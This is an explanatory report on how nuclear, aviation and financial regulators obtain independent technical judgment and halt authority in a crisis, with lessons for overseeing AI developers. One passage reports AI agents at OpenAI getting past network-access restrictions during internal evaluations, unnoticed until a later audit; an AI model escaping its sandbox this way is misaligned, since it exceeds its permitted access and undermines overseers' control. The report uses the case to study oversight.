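# How regulators get independent technical judgment in a crisis, and what could be adapted to AI

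## What is independent technical judgment, and why does a regulator need it in a crisis?

A safety regulator is a public body that sets the conditions under which firms may run a dangerous activity, checks whether they meet them, and acts when they do not. Most of what it knows about the activity comes from the firms. The company behind a reactor, an airliner or an AI model employs the people who understand it and holds the measurements. A regulator can normally manage this dependence because it has months to ask questions and test the answers. In a crisis it may have only a day, and the firm best placed to describe the danger would also bear the cost of stopping.

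Independent technical judgment is a regulator's ability to assess danger using evidence and expertise that the regulated firm does not control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that many states adopt as national rules. Its guide for nuclear regulators, *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (2018), says they need independence mainly so that they can judge and enforce without unwarranted pressure from interests that conflict with safety. The guide does not ask regulators to treat firms as adversaries, and it says no regulator can be wholly independent of the government that funds it and writes its law.

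### Asymmetry, capture, delegation and the halt order

Information asymmetry means that a firm knows much more about its own system than the regulator does. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Wills finds it in AI, aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection. Economists usually treat it as a problem that disclosure can solve, because a regulator who has the firm's information can in principle understand what the firm has done. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) disputes this for the most capable AI systems, arguing that disclosure can end a company's secrecy but does not narrow the gap between what the systems can do and what their overseers can understand.

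Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it oversees, through money, careers or shared outlook. Scholars disagree about how broadly to define it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) apply the term only when an industry intended the shift away from the public interest and worked for it, not whenever an industry benefits from regulation. They call capture "strong" if the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new agency, and "weak" if the regulation still does more good than harm, but less good than it could. Wills uses the term more loosely, for supervisors who become too deferential to an industry that can pay much higher salaries. The strict definition helps avoid treating every regulatory failure as proof of capture, a mistake Carpenter and Moss think is very common. The looser definition also covers drift that nobody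 planned, which matters because a regulator that hesitates to order a halt does the same damage whether or not the industry intended it.

A regulator can come to favor a firm's views simply by learning from the firm, even without being captured. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), drawing on the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, notes that the expertise firms offer regulators is mixed with self-interest.

A regulator delegates when it lets a firm's employees, or a private body, make safety findings on its behalf. Regulators usually do this because they are short of people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that private auditors should do most of the work of auditing AI, under public oversight, because most governments struggle to build and keep enough expertise to audit systems that change so fast. But a regulator that hands over the findings risks losing the ability to check them. The IAEA guide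 accepts outside experts if they are impartial and free of conflicts of interest, but it leaves responsibility with the regulator and expects the regulator's own staff to be able to assess both the experts' advice and the firms' submissions.

A halt order is a legally binding instruction to stop operating, releasing, training or using a system. A critical audit or a public warning may lead to one, but neither obliges the firm to do anything. Wills proposes that supervisors of AI developers be able to delay a release, require changes to a system and, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

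### Five things a halt decision needs

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that control over an AI system requires identifiable people who have information, authority, independence and time. Information needs to be split further, because a regulator can hold data that nobody on its staff understands. A regulator's independence therefore depends on five things, each of little use without the others: access to raw data, staff who can interpret them, legal power to act, protection from pressure, and speed.

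A regulator needs specialists to interpret raw data, meaning the logs, readings and test results themselves rather than a firm's summary of them. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic, which came from AI agents getting past restrictions on their network access during internal training and security evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the engineers did not grasp the traffic's wider significance until an audit in July, although they were the people closest to the system and had the evidence. A regulator with the same logs but no specialists would probably not have done better.

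Specialists also need data. Whether an AI law applies to a developer can depend on how much computing power went into a model, what the model can do and who uses it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a regulator has no authority to demand these facts until it has established that the law applies. The problem is worst for models that a company runs only internally. A regulator could employ excellent machine-learning researchers and still not know that such a model exists. New York's RAISE Act partly addresses this by making large developers file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. California's equivalent, SB 53, has no such requirement.

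Regulators have trouble hiring AI researchers. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a finding of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise", which it links to uncompetitive pay. The kind of expertise also matters. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* borrows a distinction from the sociologists Collins and Evans between people who can talk credibly with practitioners and people who can do the work themselves. AI regulators today rely on the first kind of expertise, which becomes less adequate as AI systems become harder to understand.

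The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, had ample legal power over Bernard Madoff. His firm was a Ponzi scheme, which paid earlier investors with later investors' money. Insurance Journal (2009) reported that the SEC investigated the firm five times and caught Madoff in lies, but never properly examined his trading. A summary by the law firm Cooley of the SEC inspector general's findings describes teams made up entirely of lawyers, many with little experience of equity and options trading. Another team looked for a different offence, trading ahead of customers' orders, because that was the one its members knew.

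The same case shows that protection from pressure achieves little by itself. Such protection covers careers and politics as well as money; the IAEA guide, for instance, recommends that a regulator's budget should not depend on the fines it imposes or be approved by a ministry that promotes nuclear power. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that any improper connection with Madoff or his family had influenced the examiners' work, yet they missed the fraud.

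Speed means reaching a judgment while a halt can still change the outcome. At Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology firms, depositors withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March 2023. Management expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, and the state regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The Federal Reserve (2023), the US central bank and one of the bank's supervisors, counted 31 supervisory warnings that the bank had left unaddressed, three times the average for its peers. Supervisors had underestimated some of the bank's weaknesses and had been slow to make it fix the ones they found. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review attributes this partly to an approach that valued consensus and kept gathering evidence while the bank deteriorated. But deciding faster is not enough. A regulator that must decide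 within the hour, with no evidence of its own, can only take the operator's word or order a halt without knowing whether it is needed.

### Four designs

Governments have tried to supply these things in different ways. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases government inspectors, called resident inspectors, permanently at nuclear power plants. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, which later absorbed a technical support organisation, a body of engineers and scientists that does analysis for a regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturers' employees. Congress tightened this arrangement after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had grounded later than other regulators did. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)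 and the US Chemical Safety Board investigate accidents with their own staff and publish their findings, but they cannot order anyone to stop an activity.

### What an independent report is worth: an example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. A regulator faces 100 alarms at industrial plants. The danger is real in 10 of them, so before any report arrives, each alarm has a 10% chance of being real. The regulator receives one report on each alarm and halts the plant if the report is a warning.

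The operator reports "safe" in 98% of the safe cases and 80% of the dangerous ones. An independent inspector reports "safe" in 90% of the safe cases and 20% of the dangerous ones. The operator can report a dangerous plant as safe without lying, because its engineers may share the assumptions that caused the fault or hesitate to stop a plant on weak evidence.

The chance of danger after a given report is the number of dangerous cases that produce that report, divided by all the cases that produce it. The operator reports "safe" in 88.2 of the 90 safe cases and 8 of the 10 dangerous ones, so the chance of danger after an operator's "safe" is 8 divided by 96.2, or 8.3%. The inspector reports "safe" in 81 of the safe cases and 2 of the dangerous ones, so the chance is 2 divided by 83, or 2.4%. The same calculation gives the chance of danger after a warning.

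To compare the two, the regulator needs to measure their harms on the same scale. If a halt does 1 unit of harm, whether or not it was necessary, and a danger that nobody halts does 5, then halting is the better choice whenever the chance of danger exceeds one in five.

| Over 100 cases | Relying on the operator | Relying on the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger after "safe" | 8.3% | 2.4% |
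| Chance of danger after a warning | 53% | 47% |
| Halts | 3.8 | 17 |
| of which needless | 1.8 | 9 |
| Dangers left running | 8 | 2 |
| Total cost | 43.8 | 27 |

An operator's warning is slightly more credible than an inspector's, as one would expect when a party speaks against its own interest. But the operator says "safe" so often that this report only lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 8.3%. A regulator that received no reports and never ordered a halt would incur a loss of 50 over the 100 cases. Listening to the operator reduces that loss by 6.2, while listening to the inspector reduces it by 23. The inspector causes five times as many needless halts, or about seven more, but the loss is still much smaller because six more dangers are caught in time.

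In a real crisis, the regulator may receive conflicting reports from the operator and the inspector. If the operator says the system is safe, the inspector warns that it isn't, and their errors are unrelated, the chance of danger is 42%, about twice the level at which halting becomes the better choice.

This gain depends on where the inspector's evidence comes from. Suppose the inspector sees only the operator's data, and those data look safe in 8 of the 10 dangerous cases. An inspector who reads them faithfully will only repeat the operator's reports, so the cost returns to 43.8 and the gain disappears. Being more suspicious does not restore it, because each halt ordered when the data look safe costs 1 and prevents an average of 0.42 in damage. Outside this example, an expert may sometimes notice something in the data that the operator overlooked, so some of the gain may remain. But expertise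 cannot recover what the operator never recorded or chose to leave out.

The SEC's examiners put themselves in this position with Madoff. He had given them his account number at the Depository Trust Company, an independent clearing agency. Benefits Canada reported that a check there would have shown at once that he was trading nowhere near the volume he claimed, and that Madoff was astonished nobody made it. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, called the failure to verify the trades with any independent third party perhaps the most egregious in the investigation. Kotz (2009) requested and obtained the clearing agency's records for his own inquiry.

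Independent judgment can still be wrong. The inspector in the example misses two dangers in ten, and more than half of the halts that follow the inspector's warnings are needless. The NRC's own experts erred in 1979, when they feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island might explode. With the example's invented error rates, the regulator would do better to rely on the operator rather than the inspector if an unhalted danger cost less than 2.2 times as much as a halt. A regulator that wants to halt on its own evidence therefore also needs its own estimate of what the halt will cost, a figure that the operator usually holds too.

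## What do resident inspectors give the US nuclear regulator?

Resident inspectors let the NRC see for itself what happens inside a nuclear plant. They work there every day, know its equipment and staff, and can be in the control room within minutes when something goes wrong. They cannot shut the plant down, because that decision belongs to officials in the regional offices and at headquarters. In 2001 those officials drafted a shutdown order for a plant in Ohio but did not issue it, and a few months later workers there found severe corrosion.

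### From a two-site trial to every plant

Until the late 1970s, the NRC's inspectors worked from five regional offices and travelled to the plants. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, a 1983 report by Congress's audit office, found that these inspectors spent only about a quarter of their time on site, and much of that reading records. A maintenance log, for example, contains only what the operator chose to write down.

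In 1974 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began a trial that ran until late 1976, basing an inspector near a cluster of reactors at each of two locations. Greher, Thompson and Slider (1980), in *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program*, recount that the inspectors spent more time on site and came to know the plants better, and that the NRC became more aware of problems there. The agency then compared four designs, which were the cluster arrangement, a full-time inspector at each site, and round-the-clock inspection with or without constant monitoring of the control room. It chose the full-time inspector, which would more than double the time on site for 30% more money. The round-the-clock options cost much more without making inspectors correspondingly more useful. The NRC recognised that its choice carried the greatest risk to objectivity, because one inspector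 would usually work alone among the operator's employees.

The commissioners approved the plan in June 1977, and 20 inspectors moved from the regional offices to plants in the summer of 1978. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The first NRC inspectors to arrive came from the regional office, about six hours after the accident began. That July the commissioners decided that most sites should have at least two resident inspectors.

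At the end of November 1979, the NRC had 57 resident inspectors in place and wanted 157 within a year. It had filled 94% of its target by December 1980, according to NRC's *Task I.B.2*, part of the agency's record of its response to the accident. But the new residents came from the experienced regional inspectors, many of whom resigned when told to move. GAO quotes an internal memo from November 1980 that put the past year's loss of reactor inspectors at 17%, compared with 3.5% the year before. New recruits needed 18 to 24 months of training. For a time, putting more inspectors at the plants left the NRC with fewer regional specialists to support them.

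### From a walk through the plant to an order

Each plant has at least two resident inspectors, one of them senior. In 2022 the NRC had about 150, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. Most have degrees in engineering or science, and some served in the Navy's nuclear programme or worked in the industry. Before they qualify, a board of at least three people examines how well they can apply their training to likely situations. They take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years. The agency pays them on a special salary scale and offers incentives to relocate and stay, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*.

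Resident inspectors move around the plant without an escort, get documents themselves and approach staff directly. Federal rules require the operator to give inspectors the same immediate access as its own employees have, and forbid it to announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks. This makes it harder for the operator to prepare a good impression.

On an ordinary day an inspector reads the operators' log, watches a test or a repair, asks employees whether they have safety concerns and checks that the plant has fixed the faults it recorded. Under detailed instructions written after Three Mile Island, inspectors had to check that safety systems were correctly lined up, look for unauthorised wires bypassing a circuit, and watch maintenance crews for mistakes such as using the wrong lubricant. The inspectors' findings go into public reports every quarter.

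No inspector understands a whole nuclear plant, so the regional offices send specialists in subjects such as welding, radiation protection and security, and the resident is a generalist who knows when to call them. This support has sometimes fallen short. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014) reports a survey of residents by the NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog. Only 52% felt that they got timely, high-quality technical help with regulatory questions, and 53% could easily find the right person at headquarters to ask. More of them, 79%, thought their training was adequate. Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists and once an NRC instructor, recalled that the agency had assigned a recruit with 30 years' experience of one reactor type to work on the other. A year later, *Supporting the Nuclear Front Line* (Lochbaum, 2015) credited the NRC with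 accepting the criticism and starting to collect residents' views on the support they received.

Suppose an inspector discovers that a backup cooling pump will not start. The case is imaginary, but the steps are real:

1. The inspector tells the plant's operators at once. The plant's licence limits how long the reactor may run without that pump. If the time runs out, the operator must shut the reactor down itself, without waiting for an order.
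2. The inspector reports to a supervisor at the regional office, who can bring in specialists.
3. If the fault reflects a failing by the operator, NRC staff grade it by the risk it created: green for very low, then white, yellow and red.
4. The grades feed into a table called the Action Matrix, which sets how much extra inspection the plant receives and when senior officials step in.
5. If the danger will not wait, senior officials can skip the grading and order the plant to change how it operates or to stop. The order can take effect immediately, and the operator can contest it afterwards.

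The Commission loosened the fourth step in January 2026. A white finding that the operator identified itself no longer counts in the Action Matrix, although inspectors still follow it up (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). This rewards operators for looking for their own faults, but it also means a plant with several such findings may get less attention than it would have under the old rule.

### Plant readings for headquarters

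Resident inspectors cannot watch every instrument during an accident, and the engineers who would advise on an evacuation are mostly elsewhere. At Three Mile Island, those engineers depended on telephone calls for information about the plant. The NRC later built the Emergency Response Data System, a direct link from each plant's computers to the NRC's operations centre, and made participation compulsory in 1991.

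An operator must switch on the link within an hour of declaring an alert or a more serious emergency. The plant's computer then sends new readings at least once a minute. They cover the reactor coolant's temperature and pressure, the water level, the state of the emergency cooling system, conditions inside the containment building, radiation, and the wind that would carry a release. NRC engineers can use these readings to make their own estimate of the damage while plant staff handle the emergency.

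With the link, the NRC does not have to rely on the operator's description of events, but it still relies on the operator's instruments. If a gauge fails, headquarters receives the same wrong figure as the control room. A resident can go and look at the equipment, or ask the operators why two readings disagree. The link also depends on plant staff recognising an emergency, because it does not send data continuously in normal operation.

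### Knowing the plant without taking its side

Inspectors become more useful as they learn a plant, but over the same years they also grow closer to the people they inspect. Residents told GAO they needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a site. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in the isolated faults they had noticed early on, which led them to deeper problems.

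To protect residents' objectivity, the NRC discourages them from attending social events with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationship with the staff. It also limits how long they may stay. The limit was three years at first and five from 1981. The NRC removed it in 1984, restored the five-year limit in 1988, and now allows seven years.

In 1983, GAO opposed forcing inspectors to move between plants. It argued that this would drive out experienced people and that there were cheaper safeguards, such as changing an inspector's supervisor every three years or sending inspectors to another plant for two weeks. One resident told GAO that it is easier to judge whether a plant is clean after seeing others. Canada had kept two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and its regulator knew of no case of lost objectivity, though it might have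 missed one. The NRC's guidance for supervisors suggests looking for inspectors who stop checking the operator's statements or become defensive when colleagues criticise the plant.

In 1997 the commissioners asked their staff to re-examine the balance between inspectors' expertise and objectivity. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) compared the inspectors' experience with that of inspectors in 1994.

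| | 1994 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents: average years at current site | 1.79 | 1.36 |
| Residents: average years in the programme | 3.01 | 2.66 |
| Senior residents: average years at current site | 2.33 | 2.13 |
| Senior residents: average years in the programme | 7.46 | 6.88 |
| Share of all residents leaving the programme in the year | 11.0% | 22.3% |

The average resident below senior rank had been at their plant for 16 months, which was within the time residents said they needed to learn it. The five-year limit explains little of this. If everyone stayed for five years and moves were evenly spread, the average time served at any moment would be two and a half years. Senior residents were not far below that, but the others were well below it because so many had left or been promoted. Of the 39 people who left the programme in 1997, 17 left the agency, and only one of those retired.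 Replacements often reached a plant within six months of joining the NRC and finished qualifying while they worked there.

Callan's evidence is much stronger on expertise than on objectivity. The paper concludes that the five-year limit had contributed to objectivity, but it reports no measurement of objectivity under any limit. The move to seven years began as a budget proposal, not as a finding that inspectors stayed impartial for longer. The proposal was to suspend relocations for two years, which would save $1.75 million and serve as a trial of a longer stay.

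### What happened when it mattered

During the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC mistakenly feared that a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor vessel could explode. Hot metal around the fuel had reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, some of which collected at the top of the vessel. Hydrogen needs oxygen to explode. NRC engineers near Washington calculated that radiation was splitting the cooling water and releasing oxygen, so the bubble might become explosive within days. They had overlooked that in water so rich in hydrogen, the oxygen recombines almost as soon as it forms. Victor Stello, an NRC engineer at the site, disputed the calculation, and specialists outside the agency supported him. By then, newspapers had reported the fear and many residents had fled.

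Officials at headquarters had made a less famous mistake earlier, on 30 March, when they recommended an evacuation after hearing of a radiation reading of 1,200 millirems an hour. A helicopter had taken the reading directly above the plant's exhaust stack, but the officials thought it came from beyond the site boundary, partly because it happened to match a figure they had just calculated for the ground there. The measurement was genuine and they were trained to interpret it, but they had nobody at the plant who could tell them where it had been taken.

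The Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, had resident inspectors in 1987, but the NRC learned from a tip that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room. It sent inspectors to watch the control room around the clock, and on 31 March, about a week after the tip, it ordered the plant to shut down. The reactors stayed shut for about two years.

The speed of that order is impressive, but the NRC's inspectors had failed to catch the problem themselves. Inspectors who visit a control room for part of the day can easily miss what happens at night, and ten years earlier the NRC had decided that constant monitoring cost too much. But a permanent inspector also gives employees someone nearby to tell, and receiving allegations is part of a resident's job. The NRC could act on this tip within days because it didn't need a calculation to establish that a sleeping operator is unsafe.

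At Davis-Besse, in Ohio, the evidence was less certain. Inspections at another plant in early 2001 had found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. That August the NRC asked the plants most likely to have the same problem to inspect by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its planned refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order that would have closed the plant by 31 December, but after negotiations the agency let it run until 16 February. In March workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep through the steel lid. Only a lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure coolant.

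In a December 2002 report, the NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also concluded that it had informally come to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, whereas the law required reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and defended his staff's technical judgment. The staff did not know about the hole when they accepted the February date, but they knew that the plant might well have cracks and that nobody had properly looked.

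Under the assumptions in the example of the 100 alarms, a shutdown was the better choice once the chance of danger was slightly above one in five. A regulator that waits until it is almost certain is acting as though an accident were hardly worse than a shutdown. More inspectors can't correct that, because better evidence improves the estimate of the danger but doesn't change how likely danger must be before officials act.

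The inspectors had also missed the corrosion itself. Boric acid had been collecting on the lid for years, and Congress's auditors concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found the damage but had relied on incomplete and inaccurate information about the plant. Some of that information came from FirstEnergy, which admitted in 2006 that employees had misled the agency about earlier inspections and agreed to pay $28 million. Although the residents had an office at the plant, they could not easily check the lid themselves, because it was hard to reach and could not be accessed at all while the reactor was running.

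In March 2011 the NRC had to judge an accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, where it had no inspectors of its own. Japan had ordered people within 20 kilometres of the damaged reactors to leave. On 16 March the NRC advised Americans to stay at least 50 miles (80 kilometres) away. Its staff had very little reliable data from the plant, so they ran computer models of a release using their own assumptions about the damage to the fuel. They also believed that a pool holding used fuel at the fourth reactor had lost its water, but later evidence from the pool showed that it had not. The NRC made its judgment independently, without waiting for the Japanese government's assessment or adopting it. Its advice was more cautious than the pool's actual condition required, although nobody outside the plant could have established that condition that week.

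### How much depends on the inspector

*The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), by the economist Jonathan Feinstein, uses records from more than 1,000 inspections to test how reliably NRC inspectors found violations. This is hard to test because the records list only the violations that inspectors detected. A clean report may mean that the plant had no violations or that the inspector missed them.

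Feinstein's method treats each recorded violation as the result of two separate events:

chance of a recorded violation = chance that a violation exists × chance that the inspector detects it

He estimated both parts together. Features of the plant and its owner helped explain whether a violation existed, and the inspector's identity helped explain whether anyone detected it. A third part of the model covered abnormal occurrences, the NRC's term for significant safety events.

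A hypothetical example shows why he needed to separate them. Plant A has a violation at half of its inspections, and its inspector detects 40% of them. Plant B has one at a quarter of its inspections, and its inspector detects 80%. Both inspectors therefore report violations in 20% of their inspections, although A breaks the rules twice as often. If the inspectors swap plants, A's figure rises to 40% and B's falls to 10%. An analyst can start to distinguish a plant with few violations from one whose inspector misses them by comparing what different inspectors record in similar conditions.

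Feinstein found that detection varied substantially between inspectors. There was no complete list of violations to check this result against, so it depends on the model's assumptions, and it describes the programme's early years. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, acknowledges that the NRC's regions also differed widely in how many low-risk findings they recorded, with the gap peaking in 2013. Training later narrowed the gap, but King, the agency's executive director for operations, still considers the test for recording a minor fault open to subjective interpretation.

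Having two residents at a plant gives some protection against one weak inspector. So do visits from specialists, who have different habits and no daily relationship with the operator. Feinstein's result is therefore directly relevant to the changes the NRC made in 2026.

### The programme in late 2026

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved the largest reduction in routine inspection since the present system began in 2000. A 2024 law had required the agency to make its oversight more efficient, and an executive order of May 2025 had directed it to cut unnecessary burdens. Together with related changes, the decision lowers inspection hours by 38%. King gives the previous level as 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors, so about 1,250 would remain. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm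 Morgan Lewis, puts the cut in security inspection at about 50%.

NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* confirms that each operating plant will still have two resident inspectors. Most of the savings come from making regional specialists' inspections smaller, less frequent or, in some cases, remote. Residents will also spend 232 fewer hours a year on routine inspections at each site, and will use some of that time to help with engineering, security and emergency planning. King expects the regional offices to have fewer people to send.

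Residents will now do part of the regional specialists' work. In 1980, Greher and colleagues had pointed to those specialists to answer Congress's doubts about the breadth of the inspectors' knowledge. The Commission's decision, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), calls for extra training to prepare the residents.

The case for the cuts rests on the industry's record. King reports that events that could have led towards an accident have fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and that emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half their level in the first years of the system, despite a slight recent rise. Inspection hours fell by only 7% over the same period. Some inspections also produced very few findings. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that plants now manage security, radiation protection and emergency planning well themselves (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump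 has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*).

Shutdowns and near-accidents are good evidence because they do not depend much on an inspector noticing them. Findings are weaker evidence because, as Feinstein said, an inspection that finds little may be unnecessary or may be bad at finding things. For example, low-risk findings in King's figures reached their lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again afterwards. King's team gave these findings less weight in deciding that a cut was justified, but used them in choosing which procedures to shorten. Even shutdowns and near-accidents only show how plants behaved under the old level of inspection. An NRC employee who spoke to Nilsen did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident but thought that inspectors would miss things: "We have found stuff the plants did not find."

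The deepest cut the commissioners added was to engineering inspections, which look for hidden flaws in safety equipment and took an average of 280 hours a year at each site. King proposed reducing that to 175. The commissioners accepted a 175-hour inspection but only every three years, or about 58 hours a year, roughly a fifth of the old figure. They also suspended a planned review of whether the existing engineering inspections worked, and asked for a review of the new ones two years after they begin.

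NRC staff have run security exercises that test the plants' guards with mock attacks. By 2028 the plants will run these exercises themselves while the NRC observes, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports.

The NRC is also losing people who could interpret what the inspectors see. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that 510 employees had left in 16 months and 59 had joined, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Many of those who left were senior specialists.

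The commissioners asked for an assessment of the combined effect of all the recent changes. Their decision also allows the staff to increase inspections again if they observe a significant decline in safety, but it does not define a significant decline. In a letter of 18 September published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC what level of performance would make it restore a requirement it had removed.

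## How did Japan rebuild its nuclear regulator after Fukushima?

Japan's nuclear regulator used to belong to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 Japan replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a commission of five experts with its own technical staff. The NRA has since kept several reactors shut for years against their owners' wishes. But in 2023 it broadly approved an earthquake estimate that the owner of the Hamaoka plant had manipulated, and it discovered the fraud only because a whistleblower came forward.

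### The regulator before 2011

The old regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission to investigate the accident. In July 2012 the commission concluded that the regulators had become captives of the companies they oversaw, partly because they knew less than the companies did. NISA's officials rotated through other parts of the ministry, so few stayed long enough to master reactor safety.

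The Diet commission gave an example from the early 1990s. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a second government body, decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, and it asked the operators to write the justification. Such a loss later disabled the cooling at Fukushima. In 2011 ministers depended on the plant's owner, TEPCO, for most of what they knew about the reactors.

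### Five commissioners and a staff that cannot go back

The law that founded the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) provides that its chairman and four commissioners exercise their authority independently (NRA 2012, English text). The Prime Minister appoints them for five years with the consent of both houses of the Diet. To remove one for incapacity or misconduct, the Prime Minister must hear the NRA's opinion and obtain the consent of both houses. The NRA is attached to the Environment Ministry, but the minister has no say in its safety decisions.

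The law bars anyone who works for a nuclear company or its trade association from being a commissioner, but it does not exclude people who have recently left. A 2012 government guideline also ruled out anyone the industry had employed or paid substantially in the previous three years, but a new government set it aside when choosing commissioners in 2014.

A separate provision, known as the no-return rule, bars the NRA's staff from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear power. Japanese officials normally change posts every few years, and an official who expects to return to METI has a reason not to offend it. For the first five years, the rule allowed exceptions for compelling reasons.

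The rule works in only one direction, so METI officials can still move to the NRA. In 2022, former METI officials held its three most senior staff posts. The rule also makes the NRA a less attractive employer because it closes off some careers open to other officials.

### Bringing the engineers inside

NISA's technical support organisation was the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a public body of about 400 people that analysed accidents and carried out some inspections. The NRA absorbed JNES in March 2014, which brought the NRA's staff to about 1,000.

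The merger let commissioners put questions directly to the engineers who did the analysis. But a separate organisation can publicly disagree with the regulator more easily than the regulator's own employees can. France kept its support organisation separate for more than 20 years and published many of its opinions, then merged it with the regulator in 2025. Japan still has a committee of outside reactor experts, but under the founding law it examines a question only when the NRA instructs it to. In *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima*, Katsuta, who was a member of that committee, and his co-author Suzuki list the lack of any independent body to evaluate the NRA as one of the remaining problems.

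### New standards for old plants

Before 2012 the regulator could tighten its standards but had no clear legal power to impose them on plants that were already licensed. The amended reactor law lets the NRA apply new standards to existing plants (known as backfitting) and stop any plant that does not meet them. New standards took effect in July 2013, and every reactor had to pass a review against them before restarting.

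The NRA's hardest use of this power concerned a backup facility that would keep a reactor under control after a terrorist attack, such as a deliberate aircraft crash. Plants had five years to build it. In 2017 the NRA moved the start of that period to the date it approved the main plant's detailed construction plans. The companies asked for more time in 2019, saying the work had become larger and harder. The NRA refused, partly because letting deadlines slip would make backfitting impossible, according to a history of the deadline by a citizens' group that monitors the NRA (Sakagami 2026, *「テロ対策施設」猶予期間*). In March 2020 Kyushu Electric shut down the first reactor at its Sendai plant because the facility was not ready.

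The companies asked again in October 2025, this time for three more years. The NRA refused in February 2026 because they had given no specific, quantified grounds. However, nearly all the facilities had missed the deadline, so in April it decided that the five years should start later, once it had confirmed that the main plant was ready for use. The NRA's *令和７年度原子力規制委員会年次報告の概要*, a summary of its annual report to March 2026, explains that the operator can concentrate on the backup facility once work on the main plant is finished. Reactors whose deadline had already passed get no extra time. This is a real concession, since a reactor can now run for up to five years without the facility, but the NRA made it through a general rule rather than by extending the deadline for a company about to miss it.

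### Inspectors who can go where they want

In its first years, the NRA had strong powers over applications but weak powers over inspections. The law set out in detail what inspectors should check and when. Philippe Jamet, a French regulator who led an IAEA review team in 2016, said the rules were too rigid for inspectors to respond immediately to a problem (Claims Journal, *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety*, 2016). He wanted inspectors to have access to any part of any plant at any time.

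The Diet changed the law in 2017, and a new inspection system modelled on the American one began in April 2020. The NRA's inspectors now have free access to the plants and can inspect them at any time without notice, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. They also use the American colour grades to rate their findings.

### What the Prime Minister may not decide

In a nuclear emergency, the Prime Minister heads a response headquarters and can give instructions to ministries, local governments and the operator. Under Article 20 of Japan's nuclear emergency law, as amended in 2012, this power does not cover judgments that the NRA must make solely on technical and expert knowledge to keep a nuclear plant safe.

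The events of 12 March 2011 show why the Diet wanted this limit. As workers at Fukushima started pumping seawater into a reactor, people in the Prime Minister's office were discussing whether the seawater might restart the nuclear reaction. A TEPCO executive at the office phoned the plant's manager and told him to stop. The manager pretended to comply but kept pumping, which was the right decision.

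Under the present law, the steps would be as follows:

1. The NRA determines that an emergency exists and reports this to the Prime Minister, with drafts of the public notice and of the instructions to local authorities.
2. The Prime Minister declares the emergency and orders measures such as evacuation.
3. The NRA makes the technical judgments about the reactor, such as whether seawater is safe to use, and the Prime Minister cannot instruct it to reach a different one.
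4. If there is no time for the commissioners to meet, the chairman can act for the NRA in these matters alone, and reports to the next meeting.

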